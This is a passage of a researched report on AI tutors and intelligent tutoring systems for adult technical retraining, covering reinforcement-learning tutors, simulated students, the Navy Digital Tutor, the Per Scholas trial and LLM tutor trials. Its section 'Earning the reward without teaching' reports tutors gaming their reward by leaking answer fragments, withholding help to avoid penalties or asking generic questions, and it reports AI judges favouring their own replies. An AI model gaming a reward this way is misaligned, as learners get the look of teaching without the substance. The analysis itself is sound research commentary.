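| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google) | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Rewarding only immediate success tripled the rate of leaks. A moderate penalty removed most of them but reduced the gain by about five points. The pattern is not smooth, since a penalty of 1.25 did better than one of 1 on both measures, so the smaller differences probably don't mean much.

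Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between student success and good teaching, but the gain is a doubtful measure of success. The simulated student retries the same problem with the conversation still visible, so it can copy a leaked solution and get full marks. It also never changes during training, so nothing it "learns" in one session carries over to another. Some of the 36.2-point gain must come from copying, and a real learner might lose little by using a tutor that scores 25.3 instead. The researchers acknowledge that a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned would be a better measure, and that they have not tried the method with real students.

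Rewarding whole sessions also makes it harder for the model to learn which replies helped. This method gives every reply in a session the same credit, so a clumsy hint in a successful session is rewarded as much as a helpful one. Adak and colleagues note that scores for individual replies are easier to learn from but easier to game.

More detailed scoring might help. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor using a model that scores complete sessions for accuracy, leaked answers, adaptive teaching, emotional support and several other qualities, which makes it harder for the tutor to score well through a single trick. But all of these scores are based on the conversation, and a conversation can score highly without teaching the learner much.

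### Earning the reward without teaching

A hint can contain the answer without stating it. Tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with a low penalty sometimes gave the student fragments such as "2+3=?", even when prompted not to. The student then works out the final number without doing the reasoning that leads to it. The clerk's tutor could do the same by telling her that the service she wants begins with "DHC". A judge that checks only for the complete answer might miss this kind of hint.

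Banning leaked solutions too strictly makes a tutor less useful, because it can avoid leaking by not helping. LearnLM almost never gave away a solution, but the simulated student gained very little from talking to it. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the reward for solving the problem and kept only the judges, leaks fell to 3.4 percent and the student's gain fell to 7.6 points.

Simulated students may also be too easy to teach, because a language model that already knows the subject has to act like someone who only partly knows it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difficulty the competence paradox. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) studies what happens when the simulated learner shows knowledge it should lack.

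This seems to be common. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with those of real middle-school students in about 2,000 online chats with math tutors. Models given only a prompt gave too many correct answers. When the real student made an error, they made the same error at most about 3 percent of the time. Training on real dialogues made the simulated students more lifelike in most ways, but they still matched only 5 to 8 percent of errors.

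Nobody could predict every mistake a student will make, so even a perfect simulator would score well below 100 percent. But these figures are low enough to affect the tutor's training. If the simulated clerk stops being confused after one gentle hint, the tutor will learn to give one gentle hint and get no practice helping a person who is still confused afterwards.

Researchers are developing better simulators. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 learners on that learner's chess moves, English essays or math answers. In chess, the simulators predicted the player's actual move 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for a prompted GPT-5.4. When given a tutor's advice, the simulators switched to the correct move 91 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-5.4.

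This second result, which Yang and colleagues treat as another improvement, could equally be a flaw. An LLM wrote the chess advice after the games were over, so the real players never saw it, and there is no record of how many would have understood it. A simulator that always took good advice would get a perfect score, but real beginners don't always take it. Expert raters did prefer a chess tutor trained with one of these simulators to one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. This suggests that realistic mistakes are useful in training, although the raters assessed the advice, not whether anyone's chess improved.

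AI models that grade tutors may be biased toward their own replies. Scarlatos and colleagues used GPT-4o to write replies for their 2025 tutor to imitate, to help score the pairs of replies for preference training, and to grade the finished tutor. GPT-4o rated its own replies slightly above the trained tutor's, while human volunteers rated the trained tutor's clearly higher. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o favors itself, and *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* raises the same suspicion about GPT-5.

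That paper also found that SocraticLM, a model trained to teach by asking questions, avoided factual errors partly by asking generic questions that had little to do with the student's mistake. Asking a student to explain her thinking carries little risk of a factual error. A judge that rewards questions could give such a tutor high marks even if the clerk still confuses DHCP with DNS.

Developers can fix a shortcut once they notice it. After the *ClinTutor-R1* tutor started revealing diagnoses too early, its developers scored the teaching process separately from the result and heavily penalized critical failures, mainly unsafe medical advice and badly formed output. Early in training, 8 to 12 percent of the tutor's practice responses triggered this penalty, and later fewer than 2 percent did. But an AI judge decided what was unsafe, so the drop only reflects failures the judge could recognize.

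The obvious solution is to reward the tutor when real learners do well on a delayed, unassisted test, but this is impractical. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues simulated eight sessions for each of 10,000 training problems. With real people, a single pass through those problems would take 80,000 sessions, and every reward would arrive days late. A developer could more realistically train the tutor with simulated students and then check the finished version on a few hundred real ones.

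Technical retraining poses a further difficulty because its problems can be harder to mark automatically. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used only problems with a single numerical answer, which software can mark instantly. But a laptop that won't connect may have several plausible faults, and part of a technician's skill is checking them in a sensible order. A company building an A+ tutor would be tempted to base the reward on multiple-choice exam questions instead, which would train the tutor to prepare people for those questions but not necessarily to teach them how to diagnose faults.

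## Trials of tutoring systems in adult technical training

Two tutoring systems have had serious tests with adults learning roughly the job the payroll clerk wants. One taught new US Navy sailors to run and repair computer networks, and the other helped learners at Per Scholas prepare for the A+ exams. Both are intelligent tutoring systems, not LLM tutors. The Navy test, the only one that measured speed, had far more dramatic results, but they are harder to interpret.

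### Building the Digital Tutor

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology, began the Digital Tutor project with the Navy in 2005. About 2,000 sailors a year took the Navy's basic IT course, yet technicians referred about 5,000 faults a year they couldn't fix to civilian experts on shore. DARPA wanted recruits to leave a 16-week course with the skill of someone who had worked in the fleet for years.

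According to *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014), the developers looked for specialists in subjects such as routers or operating systems who could also teach one person at a time. Candidates auditioned by tutoring a student for half an hour, and the developers chose 24. These tutors taught a small group of sailors one-on-one for almost all of a 16-week course, and the developers recorded every conversation. Finding the tutors and running the course took about half the project's funding. For each topic, a content author, usually one of the tutors, then worked with an engineer to turn the recorded teaching into software.

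The finished tutor gives sailors faults to fix on the software the Navy uses and tracks what they do. One part of the program uses a sailor's steps to infer what he understands, another chooses his next problem, and a third holds a typed conversation with him. The tutor rarely gives answers or direct hints. When a sailor gets stuck, it reviews what he already knows and asks him why something did or didn't happen. It also questions correct answers, which makes it harder to get by on lucky guesses. For the clerk's 169.254 fault, a tutor like this would probably ask her where a PC gets its address and leave her to think of DHCP.

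The sailors all spent about a week on each topic, and those who learned quickly got harder problems instead of finishing early. The developers used the software's flexibility to raise skill within a fixed time, not to shorten the course.

People also did a fair amount of the teaching. Sailors spent six hours a day with the tutor, then two hours in a study hall of about five people led by a Navy instructor, often with an IT expert in the last session of the week. The software could also call for a human when a conversation went beyond what it could handle. *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014) describes this help as infrequent but essential. It doesn't give a figure for how often the help was needed, so it is hard to say how well the software would do alone.

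### Three groups of twelve

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center funded by the US government, ran the final assessment in March and April 2012. IDA tested 12 graduates of the tutor's course, 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course, and 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience in the fleet. All of them worked without the tutor's help, and both groups of graduates had finished their courses at most a few weeks earlier.

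Everyone took a written test and had a 20- to 30-minute interview with a board of senior Navy technicians. They then spent two and a half days fixing faults in teams of three, half a day finding and correcting security problems, and a day building a network in teams of six. IDA took the faults from a database of 20,000 real requests for help. The table shows Fletcher and Morrison's figures. The last two columns give the tutor group's lead in standard deviations, and a negative number means the tutor group was behind.

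| Task | Digital Tutor | Classroom | Fleet | Lead over classroom (SD) | Lead over fleet (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written test (about 350 points) | 271.5 | 164.0 | 132.1 | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| Troubleshooting (average team total) | 132.4 | 49.5 | 70.0 | 7.98 | 4.19 |
| Interview (0 to 5) | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Building a network (0 to 5) | 3.89 | 1.71 | 2.73 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Security (percent of points) | 44.4 | 45.1 | 69.2 | −0.03 | −0.97 |

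In the troubleshooting exercise, the Digital Tutor teams solved 104 of the 140 problems they attempted, the fleet teams 52 of 100, and the classroom teams 33 of 87. Only the Digital Tutor teams attempted any of the hardest problems, and they solved three of five. They left behind about 0.3 harmful changes per problem attempted, compared with about one for each of the other groups. These changes matter because technicians' own repairs cause around a fifth of the faults that ships report.

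The effect sizes of 4 and 8 SD look absurdly large, partly because of how the evaluators calculated them. Each group had only four teams. A team's total combines three people's work on dozens of problems, so totals vary much less than individual scores would, and dividing by a small spread gives a large effect size. Fletcher and Casebeer analyze the same exercise problem by problem and find leads of only 0.74 SD over the fleet teams and 1.03 SD over the classroom teams. Neither calculation is comparable with an ordinary trial, which uses the spread between individuals. On the written test, which does use individual scores, the lead is still more than 3 SD.

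The publications also differ on some details. Fletcher and Casebeer give the tutor group's average on the written test as 237.9, not 271.5, and their averages for the other groups are lower too. The summary of Fletcher and Morrison's report gives a larger lead in building a network than the body does. These differences don't change which group came first, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

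The tutor's graduates did badly at security. The developers explained that the security specialist's command had recalled him soon after the human-tutored course began, and his substitutes taught much of the topic as lectures, so the software had little good tutoring to copy. Fletcher and Morrison take this as a sign that the tutor succeeded in other topics because it copied expert tutors. The classroom group also learned from lectures and got almost the same score, which supports their view. But this is only one topic, and the explanation came after the results. Experienced technicians may also learn a lot about security on the job, and the gap between the tutor group and the fleet could be due to chance.

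### How much credit the tutor deserves

A gap of 3 SD is unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups of only 12. A bigger concern is that nobody assigned sailors to the courses at random, though most of the known differences favored the other groups. The classroom graduates were the first 12 in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, and the fleet technicians' commands considered them especially capable. According to Fletcher and Casebeer, the 12 tutor graduates were drawn at random from two classes of 20. The classroom students had also scored slightly higher on the military's test of general ability. Sailors in a prominent DARPA project may still have tried harder than they would have in an ordinary course.

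Evaluators made the tests for this project, so the course may have taught to the test. The faults used in the tests came from real ships, and Navy specialists checked that the written questions were relevant to the job. But earlier rounds of testing had used the same database of faults and some of the same written questions, so the developers must have had a good idea of what the tests would contain. A Navy review also found that the classroom course covered more objectives in less depth, so a test that rewards depth would favor the tutor.

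The interviews are probably the best check on this. The board began with a common question and could then ask anything. It didn't know which of the junior sailors had used the tutor. The tutor's graduates still did better, but by about 1 standard deviation instead of 3. Interview scores tend to be less reliable than written ones, which shrinks effect sizes, so the true advantage may lie between the two.

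The classroom course may not have been very good. In an earlier test, in November 2010, sailors worked alone on 15 faults worth up to 75 points. Twenty students who had spent seven weeks with an unfinished version of the tutor averaged 26.6 points, and 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7. This difference of 1.86 SD is arguably the best single estimate of the tutor's effect on troubleshooting, because it comes from larger groups and individual scores. But many of the classroom graduates scored zero, so the tutor's lead over a good course, such as the one at Per Scholas, might be much smaller.

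The two courses also differed in nearly everything, including content, teaching method and number of hours. A comparison with the earlier, human-tutored course helps a little. On the parts of the written test that both groups took, sailors from that course averaged 143.8 points and graduates of the digital version averaged 157.8, a difference that could be due to chance. So the software seems to have preserved most of what the human tutors achieved, which is remarkable. But this comparison doesn't show whether one-on-one tutoring was necessary, or whether a classroom teacher with the same carefully chosen problems could have done nearly as well.

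Fletcher and Morrison make two further claims that would matter for retraining, since adults come to it with very different levels of schooling. In the 2010 test, troubleshooting scores varied less among the tutor's students than among the classroom graduates. In the final assessment, reading ability did not correlate with written test scores among the tutor's graduates, but it correlated at 0.5 among the classroom graduates. The second finding is weak because, with only 12 people in each group, correlations of 0 and 0.5 could easily arise by chance from the same underlying relationship.

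### How much faster it was

The tutor's graduates knew more than the classroom group despite studying for less than half as long. Assuming a five-day week for both groups, the tutor's graduates spent 480 hours with the tutor (16 weeks × 5 days × 6 hours) and 160 in study halls, for a total of 640. The classroom group spent 1,400 hours (35 weeks × 5 days × 8 hours).

This is good evidence that the tutor speeds up training, but not of how many weeks it saves, because nobody measured how long its students took to reach the classroom graduates' level. The 2010 test suggests that they reached it in troubleshooting in under seven weeks. Even so, 640 hours is a lot of study. The Navy paid its recruits to study full time, while the clerk, studying ten hours a week in the evenings, would need more than a year.

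A tutor might plausibly shorten the time needed to gain experience, as well as the time spent on instruction, because it can present at any time a fault that a technician on a ship may wait years to see. Fletcher and Morrison cite an Air Force tutor called Sherlock, which gave technicians practice in diagnosing faults in aircraft electronics. Between 20 and 25 hours with Sherlock improved their performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job. This kind of advantage would be largest for rare faults and much smaller for everyday tasks.

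### The veterans' course and the missing copies

The Department of Veterans Affairs paid for an 18-week civilian version of the course, which was closer to ordinary retraining. Of the 100 veterans who started, 83 had no job, and their average age was about 30. Fletcher (2017), in *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise*, reports that 97 finished and that the 86 who looked for work started on an average of $73,000 a year. Fletcher and Casebeer had earlier reported an average of $65,000. Both figures are far above what most newcomers to IT support earned at the time.

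There was no comparison group, however, and the course was very selective. According to Fletcher and Casebeer, 2,408 veterans registered, 837 completed the application, about 200 broadly met the criteria, and 100 got a place. Applicants needed a good score on a military aptitude test, and 44 of the 100 chosen had bachelor's degrees. Many of them would have found decent jobs anyway. The course very likely contributed something to salaries this high, but the program's results don't show how much.

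Participants in a 2017 workshop held by IDA and the National Academies agreed that the technology was ready for wider use. But nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of the Digital Tutor or an independent copy of it, and the main published evaluations share an author.

Cost is one obvious reason. Fletcher and Casebeer put the project at $35.5 million. That would be $1,775 each if spread over ten years of Navy recruits at 2,000 a year, which is cheap for a 16-week course, but $355,000 each if spread over 100 veterans. Both figures leave out running costs. The first also assumes that the course would last ten years without expensive rewriting, which is optimistic for IT, given that the systems in the 2012 assessment ran Windows XP.

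The organization that pays for a tutor is also often not the one that benefits, as Fletcher and Morrison point out. A training school would have to pay up front, while most of the savings would come later, on ships. They estimate that the tutor costs much less than sending less skilled graduates to the fleet for years of further training on the job, but those savings would not appear in a school's budget.

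Anyone with the money for a similar tutor would struggle to work out what to build. Matuschak, a researcher who designs learning tools, complains in the notes *DARPA Digital Tutor* that the published details are too thin to build on and that the later papers mostly repeat the text of the first. Nobody has explained, for example, how the program uses its estimate of what a sailor knows to choose the next problem. Matuschak infers from press coverage that a Californian company called Acuitus built the tutor. Acuitus went on to sell IT training, and some of its former staff now work on math software for young children. Much of the practical knowledge probably left with departing staff.

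### The Per Scholas trial

The second system is much more modest and covers only scenario questions, which combine several topics (Cade, Amin and colleagues, 2023, *Piloting Intelligent Tutoring Systems to Enhance Sectoral Training Programs*). The American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit research organization, developed it with Per Scholas and the University of Memphis for a 12-week IT support course that leads to the A+ certificate. Each A+ exam has about five or six scenario questions, and Per Scholas regards them as one of the biggest obstacles to passing.

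Two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, appear beside each question. The fellow student agrees with the learner's wrong answers so that the tutor can correct the character and spare the learner some embarrassment. In the pilot version, a learner who got an item wrong received a hint and a second try, and then saw the answer with an explanation. The Digital Tutor's designers avoided showing answers this way, but it suits a tool for short sessions of exam practice.

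Three Per Scholas instructors took only about 40 hours in total to write the feedback, hints and summaries for three scenarios, using questions they already had. Cade and colleagues put the cost at roughly 90 cents per scenario for each user.

The trial randomized access to the tutor among 2,543 learners in 134 classes. *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%*, a short summary of the findings from the American Institutes for Research, reports as the main result that learners with access were 25 percent more likely to earn their CompTIA certificate within a month of the end of the course. Access had no effect on whether people completed the course or earned additional certificates.

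As of early December 2026, neither the full report nor the employment and earnings results were public. The employment and earnings results were due in May according to the summary, and the schedule had already slipped once before that. American Institutes for Research's *Insights for Policymakers Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024) gave fall 2025 as the date for final results. So far, the trial shows that a tutor can help people get a certificate, but not that it helps them get a job. Per Scholas graduates with an exam-based certificate are about 72 percent more likely to find work within four months than those with none, according to American Institutes for Research's *Boosting Readiness for Tech Careers with Intelligent Tutoring*. But people who pass exams differ in many ways from people who don't, so an extra certificate earned with the tutor's help may improve the chance of finding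 work by less than that.

The summary also leaves out the certification rates, so "25 percent more likely" is hard to interpret. If 40 percent of the control group earned the certificate in time, 25 percent more is 50 percent. If 60 percent did, it is 75 percent. The same project page gives Per Scholas's usual certification rate as 80 percent, which a 25 percent increase would raise to 100 percent. The control group's rate within a month must therefore have been lower than 80 percent, perhaps because many people take their second exam later. If so, the tutor may have led some learners to take the exam sooner without changing how many eventually pass.

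The summary also has no margin of error. The 2023 plan was to give the tutor to some course sections and not others. If the trial did this, its 2,543 learners provide less information than the same number assigned individually would, because people in the same section share an instructor and tend to do well or badly together.

### When half the learners never log in

Nearly half of the learners with access never used the tutor. Leaders from the two organizations, writing in Work Shift in May 2026, say that learners preferred tools they already knew, though they didn't object to the tutor. Low use is also a problem for LLM tutors such as Khanmigo.

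As with the offer of federal training money, low use dilutes the effect that a trial measures. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of the control group and 50 percent of those with access earn the certificate, and that half of those with access use the tutor. The offer raises the rate by 10 points. If access alone does nothing for people who never log in, all of that gain comes from the other half, and

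effect among users = 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 points.

Directly comparing users with non-users would usually give the wrong answer, because the users may be more motivated to begin with. The next table adds invented rates for the two kinds of learner.

| Learners | Certified without the tutor | Certified with access |
|---|---|---|
| Those who would use it | 50% | 70% |
| Those who would never log in | 30% | 30% |
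| Everyone | 40% | 50% |

Among learners with access, 70 percent of users and 30 percent of non-users earn the certificate, but half of that 40-point gap would exist without the tutor. The two leaders write in Work Shift that learners who used the tool were more likely to pass. They may mean a comparison like this one, which would be much weaker evidence than the randomized result.

The assumption that access alone does nothing could also be wrong. Instructors with fewer questions to answer might spend more time with learners who never log in, or users might pass on what they learned to these non-users. If non-users gained 4 points this way, they would account for 2 of the 10 points, and the effect among users would be 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 points.

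According to the summary, giving learners more help getting started might increase the tutor's impact. That seems likely, but the 20 points in the example apply only to people who chose to use the tutor. Some of the others may already have had good study materials, and some may be inclined to click through the hints without thinking. Someone deciding whether to buy the tutor should mainly care about the 10 points, unless she has a plan to get more people to use it.

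Those who did use the tutor averaged six sessions of 22 minutes, or a little over two hours in a 12-week course. A large effect from so little practice is surprising. It is possible, though, because the practice concentrated on the questions that cause the most trouble, and someone just below the passing score needs only a few more points. But it makes the missing details more important, especially the margin of error and the pass rates several months later.

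The course lasted 12 weeks with or without the tutor, so the trial measured how many people had a certificate soon afterwards, not how quickly they learned. The tutor may still have saved some learners time by preventing failed exams. Checking this would require data on how long each group took to get certified.

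## Trials of LLM tutors and practice tools

Neither the Navy's tutor nor the one at Per Scholas used an LLM. Researchers have run many more trials of LLM tutors, but most were short and involved students. The best trials with adults concern writing and conversation rather than computer repair. The payroll clerk needs those skills too, because she has to apply for jobs, and help-desk technicians spend much of the day talking to annoyed people.

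### Learning to write a cover letter

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 adults a short online lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. One group then practiced rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that revised text according to these principles. Another group rewrote the letter alone, and a third did not practice. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a different letter without AI.

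The AI group's letters scored 0.38 SD higher than those of people who had practiced alone. On another unassisted test a day later, which 87 percent of participants took, the AI group led by 0.41 SD. It had also practiced for slightly less time (3.7 minutes versus 4.2) and typed about a quarter as much. Most people the researchers asked to predict the result had expected the opposite of what happened, which was that the AI group learned more with less effort.

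Practicing alone was a weak alternative, however, since people who did it wrote no better the next day than people who had skipped practice. A further experiment with 2,997 adults used a stronger comparison, in which 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years of experience revised and commented on participants' letters. On a new letter written without help, people who had practiced with the AI tool scored 0.20 SD higher than people who had worked from an editor's comments.

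This result doesn't quite show that the AI tool taught better than the editors, because GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. When other people read pairs of letters and picked the applicant they would rather interview, they chose letters from each of these two groups 51 percent of the time. In the first experiment, they chose the AI group's letters 54 percent of the time and the solo group's 50 percent. That gain is small, but being picked for an interview is closer to what a jobseeker cares about than a score for brevity.

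Lira and colleagues then tested whether people needed to use the tool at all. Some participants could view a letter the AI had revised but could not edit it. They learned as much as people who used the tool, and spent about three minutes less than people who practiced alone. So people seem to have learned mostly from seeing a good example.

Examples work well for cover letters because most of what makes a letter good is visible on the page. But if an AI tool tells the clerk that a PC with a 169.254 address can't reach its DHCP server, the answer doesn't show her how to rule out the other causes. Lira and colleagues raise the same doubt about math and programming. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did worse on a later unassisted test. A worked diagnosis might teach the clerk more than the answer alone, but the cover-letter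 experiments don't show whether it would.

### Practicing difficult conversations

LLMs can also play the other person in a conversation. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 American adults each held three four-minute text chats with an LLM that played someone in distress, such as a person who had just lost a job. Between chats, some participants got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos of a human coach (about 90 seconds in total), some got both, and a control group got neither.

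With the AI coach, 21.6 percent of people improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0 percent of those who watched the videos and 2.9 percent of the control group. Coached people encouraged the other person to say more (a gain of 0.59 SD over the control group) and were better at acknowledging feelings and showing that they had understood. They also gave less unsolicited advice, but the videos reduced this just as much. Perhaps a video is enough to teach a simple rule like "don't give advice unless asked", while personal feedback helps more when a good reply depends on what the other person just said.

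Kumar and colleagues measured the improvement in the second and third chats, minutes after the feedback, so nobody knows how long it lasted. Nearly four in five coached people showed no reliable improvement. LLMs played the distressed person, gave the coaching and scored the results. In a follow-up experiment, human raters tended to find the higher-scoring chats more empathic, which gives the LLM scores some support, but nobody tested the participants with a person who was really upset.

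Still, this kind of practice could suit the clerk. She could rehearse a call from an angry user repeatedly without taking up anyone else's time, and the LLM doesn't need to imitate the user perfectly for the rehearsal to be useful.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* is the best test of an ordinary chatbot with no special teaching instructions. 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about one of blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on that topic. One group could use AI and received a ChatGPT account, while the other could use only traditional resources such as search engines and Wikipedia.

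On a five-question test taken without AI right after studying, the control group got 56.3 percent of the answers right, and students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the students allowed AI were 5.1 points ahead on a longer test. Both gaps equal 0.27 standard deviations because scores on the second test were less spread out. Both groups studied for about 33 minutes, but the students allowed AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching.

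Only about two thirds of the students allowed to use AI did so. If access alone does nothing for people who don't use the tool, as assumed in the Per Scholas example, the immediate effect on those who did was about 0.27 ÷ 0.67 = 0.40 SD. Some of this may not be learning, because students with AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test. The researchers estimate that cheating could explain up to about a third of the immediate gain.

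About half of the AI users mainly had ChatGPT explain things, and about a third mainly had it do the work. Students who asked for explanations scored 0.44 SD above the control group on the day and 0.29 SD above it a week later. For students who had ChatGPT do the work, the lead fell from 0.33 to 0.19 SD. These students handed in better essays with AI's help, but their later essays without it were ordinary. The results don't establish that asking for explanations led to more learning, because students chose for themselves how to use ChatGPT, and the gap between 0.29 and 0.19 SD could easily be due to chance.

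A better test would train some people to ask for explanations. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. Students who got training and weekly reminders followed an average of 3.2 of six rules for good use, such as asking for one hint at a time, while students who could use the same model freely followed 2.4. The trained students also seemed to do better on quizzes taken without help. However, the analysis covered only 37 students, and the researchers moved four people between groups based on how they had used the model. The study gives decent evidence that training changes how people use a chatbot, but only weak evidence that it affects how much they learn.

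The Middlebury researchers also pooled their results with those of 13 other randomized experiments and found an average effect of 0.18 SD. This average is only a rough guide to the effect of any one tool, because the tools and their results differ a lot. Bastani and colleagues found a loss of 0.19 SD among high-school students who had practiced with unrestricted GPT-4, while several tutors designed to coach produced gains of 0.2 to 0.35 SD.

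### Training for technical and practical work

One trial involved work fairly close to the clerk's future job. According to *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which summarizes trials of AI feedback, Pankiewicz and Baker studied 248 students in an introductory programming course at a European university. When a program failed to compile, all the students saw the usual error message, and half also got an explanation from GPT-4o. After the explanations were switched off, the students who had received them finished their assignments in 27 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for the others.

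This is encouraging because technicians also have to work out what has gone wrong from obscure messages. But it shows that people worked faster after using the AI, not that they had learned faster.

*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) studied people training to be tutors. In some randomly chosen lessons, they could request an AI explanation of how best to respond to a student. The benefit depended on whether they requested one. People who request explanations may be better learners anyway, so the researchers adjusted for each person's estimated likelihood of asking. This adjustment helps, but it can't remove differences that the data don't record.

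Hands-on skills are harder for a chatbot to help with. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who worked in a real laboratory, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use LLMs as much as they liked, and the other half had the internet. Access to LLMs made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks.

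People kept their LLMs throughout this trial, so it measured assisted performance rather than learning. But it is one of the few trials that lasted about as long as a retraining course, and people who can't do a task with an LLM's help are unlikely to have learned to do it alone. Replacing a laptop's failed disk is easier than laboratory biology, and models have improved since mid-2025, so the clerk could well do better, though she would still need to handle some real laptops.

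### A physics lesson and a Python course

Students are easier to study over a whole course, and trials with them provide more evidence about which features of a tutor matter. The most striking result, however, comes from a 2025 Harvard trial of single lessons. Kestin and colleagues gave physics undergraduates, in random order, one lesson with an AI tutor built for the course and another in an active-learning classroom, where students worked on problems instead of listening to a lecture. According to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), students learned roughly twice as much with the AI tutor, as measured by a test right after the lesson.

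Live in the Future, a technology website, reports an effect of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations for 194 students, who took the test without AI. It also reports that they spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class. Good active teaching is hard to beat, so this is an impressive result. But a class lasts an hour even for someone who understood everything after 40 minutes, so part of the time saved may come from letting people leave when they are done. An immediate test also can't show whether the larger gain would have lasted until an exam.

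A five-month trial in Taipei examined how a tutor should choose the next exercise, which the Harvard lesson could not do. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught Python to high-school students who all had the same chatbot. Half the students got the exercises in each module in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program chose the difficulty of each exercise for the rest.

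This program used an LLM to count a student's serious attempts at each problem and to judge from the student's messages to the chatbot whether the student wanted to understand or just get the answer. A simple record of right and wrong answers would have been little use, because beginners almost never write correct code at the first attempt. The program used the LLM's counts and judgments to estimate the student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling. It then simulated many possible sequences of exercises, picked the one that led to the highest predicted skill, and assigned its first exercise. After each exercise, it updated its estimates and planned again.

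On a written exam with no devices, the 770 students in the analysis scored 0.15 SD higher on average if the program had chosen their exercises. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing. By contrast, the Middlebury students with the weakest academic records gained the least from ChatGPT. This may be because beginners who don't know what to ask get little out of a chatbot but can still benefit from a tutor that sets the right problem. Most adults who retrain are beginners in their new field, so the result for beginners is more relevant to them than the average.

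The gain did not come from faster learning. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive program practiced for about an hour per module and the others for half an hour or less, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Chung and colleagues find that the extra time and attempts statistically account for nearly all of the benefit, although they didn't randomize how long students practiced. They describe the result as a success in keeping students engaged, which seems fair. But the clerk has ten hours a week, so spending twice as long on each problem would mean doing half as many. The trial doesn't show whether that would be worthwhile, because the two groups didn't practice for the same number of hours.

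The paper converts 0.15 SD into six to nine months of schooling, which is a lot for an optional five-month course. It divides by the 0.20 to 0.30 SD that people are thought to gain in an ordinary school year, a benchmark that has little to do with learning Python from scratch. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the figure was "not a perfect estimate." The students volunteered and could use the certificate in college applications, so they were probably more motivated than most teenagers. In this respect they may resemble adults who need a new job.

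A chatbot tutor that withholds solutions may not improve exam results. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in a US university math course to get a chatbot called GPTutor after either the first or the second midterm. GPTutor was instructed not to give solutions, and the researchers checked 80 sessions and found none in which it did. Students with early access scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on homework, but no higher on the second midterm, and if anything slightly lower.

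The groups did not differ on the third midterm either, but by then everyone had GPTutor, so this is little evidence about its effect. The students could also use other chatbots throughout, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Chen and colleagues found that heavier users of the chatbot did worse on the third midterm, even after accounting for earlier scores. They found no such pattern for a second tool, which commented only on proofs that students had already drafted. Struggling students probably ask a chatbot for more help, so the pattern doesn't show that the chatbot did any harm. Requiring a draft first is still a sensible design, and an A+ course could easily copy it by having the tutor ask for the learner's diagnosis before discussing the fault.

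### An AI tutor with a human supervisor

Google's LearnLM barely helped a simulated student in the tests described earlier, but it did much better with real students when supervised by human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, reports a trial in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a student got a math question wrong, the platform offered a written hint, a text chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor approved or changed them.

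More than 90 percent of students corrected their mistake after a chat with LearnLM or a human tutor, compared with 65 percent after a hint. Answering the first question on the next topic correctly is a better sign of learning. Students did so 66.2 percent of the time after LearnLM, 60.7 percent after a human tutor and 56.2 percent after a hint. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, but its lead over hints is much less likely to be.

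The supervisors accepted 76.4 percent of LearnLM's messages with little or no change, and found factual errors in only five of 3,617. Their most common reason for stepping in was that LearnLM was asking too many questions. Students who already had the answer wanted to move on, and some got frustrated and lost interest. An adult with an hour to study after work may have even less patience for unnecessary questions.

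The trial therefore supports using AI to help human tutors more than replacing them. A tutor who only has to approve most messages can look after several students at once, and most of the supervisors said they liked this feature best. A program like Per Scholas, which already employs instructors, could adopt this arrangement more easily than someone studying alone.

### Two years of Khanmigo

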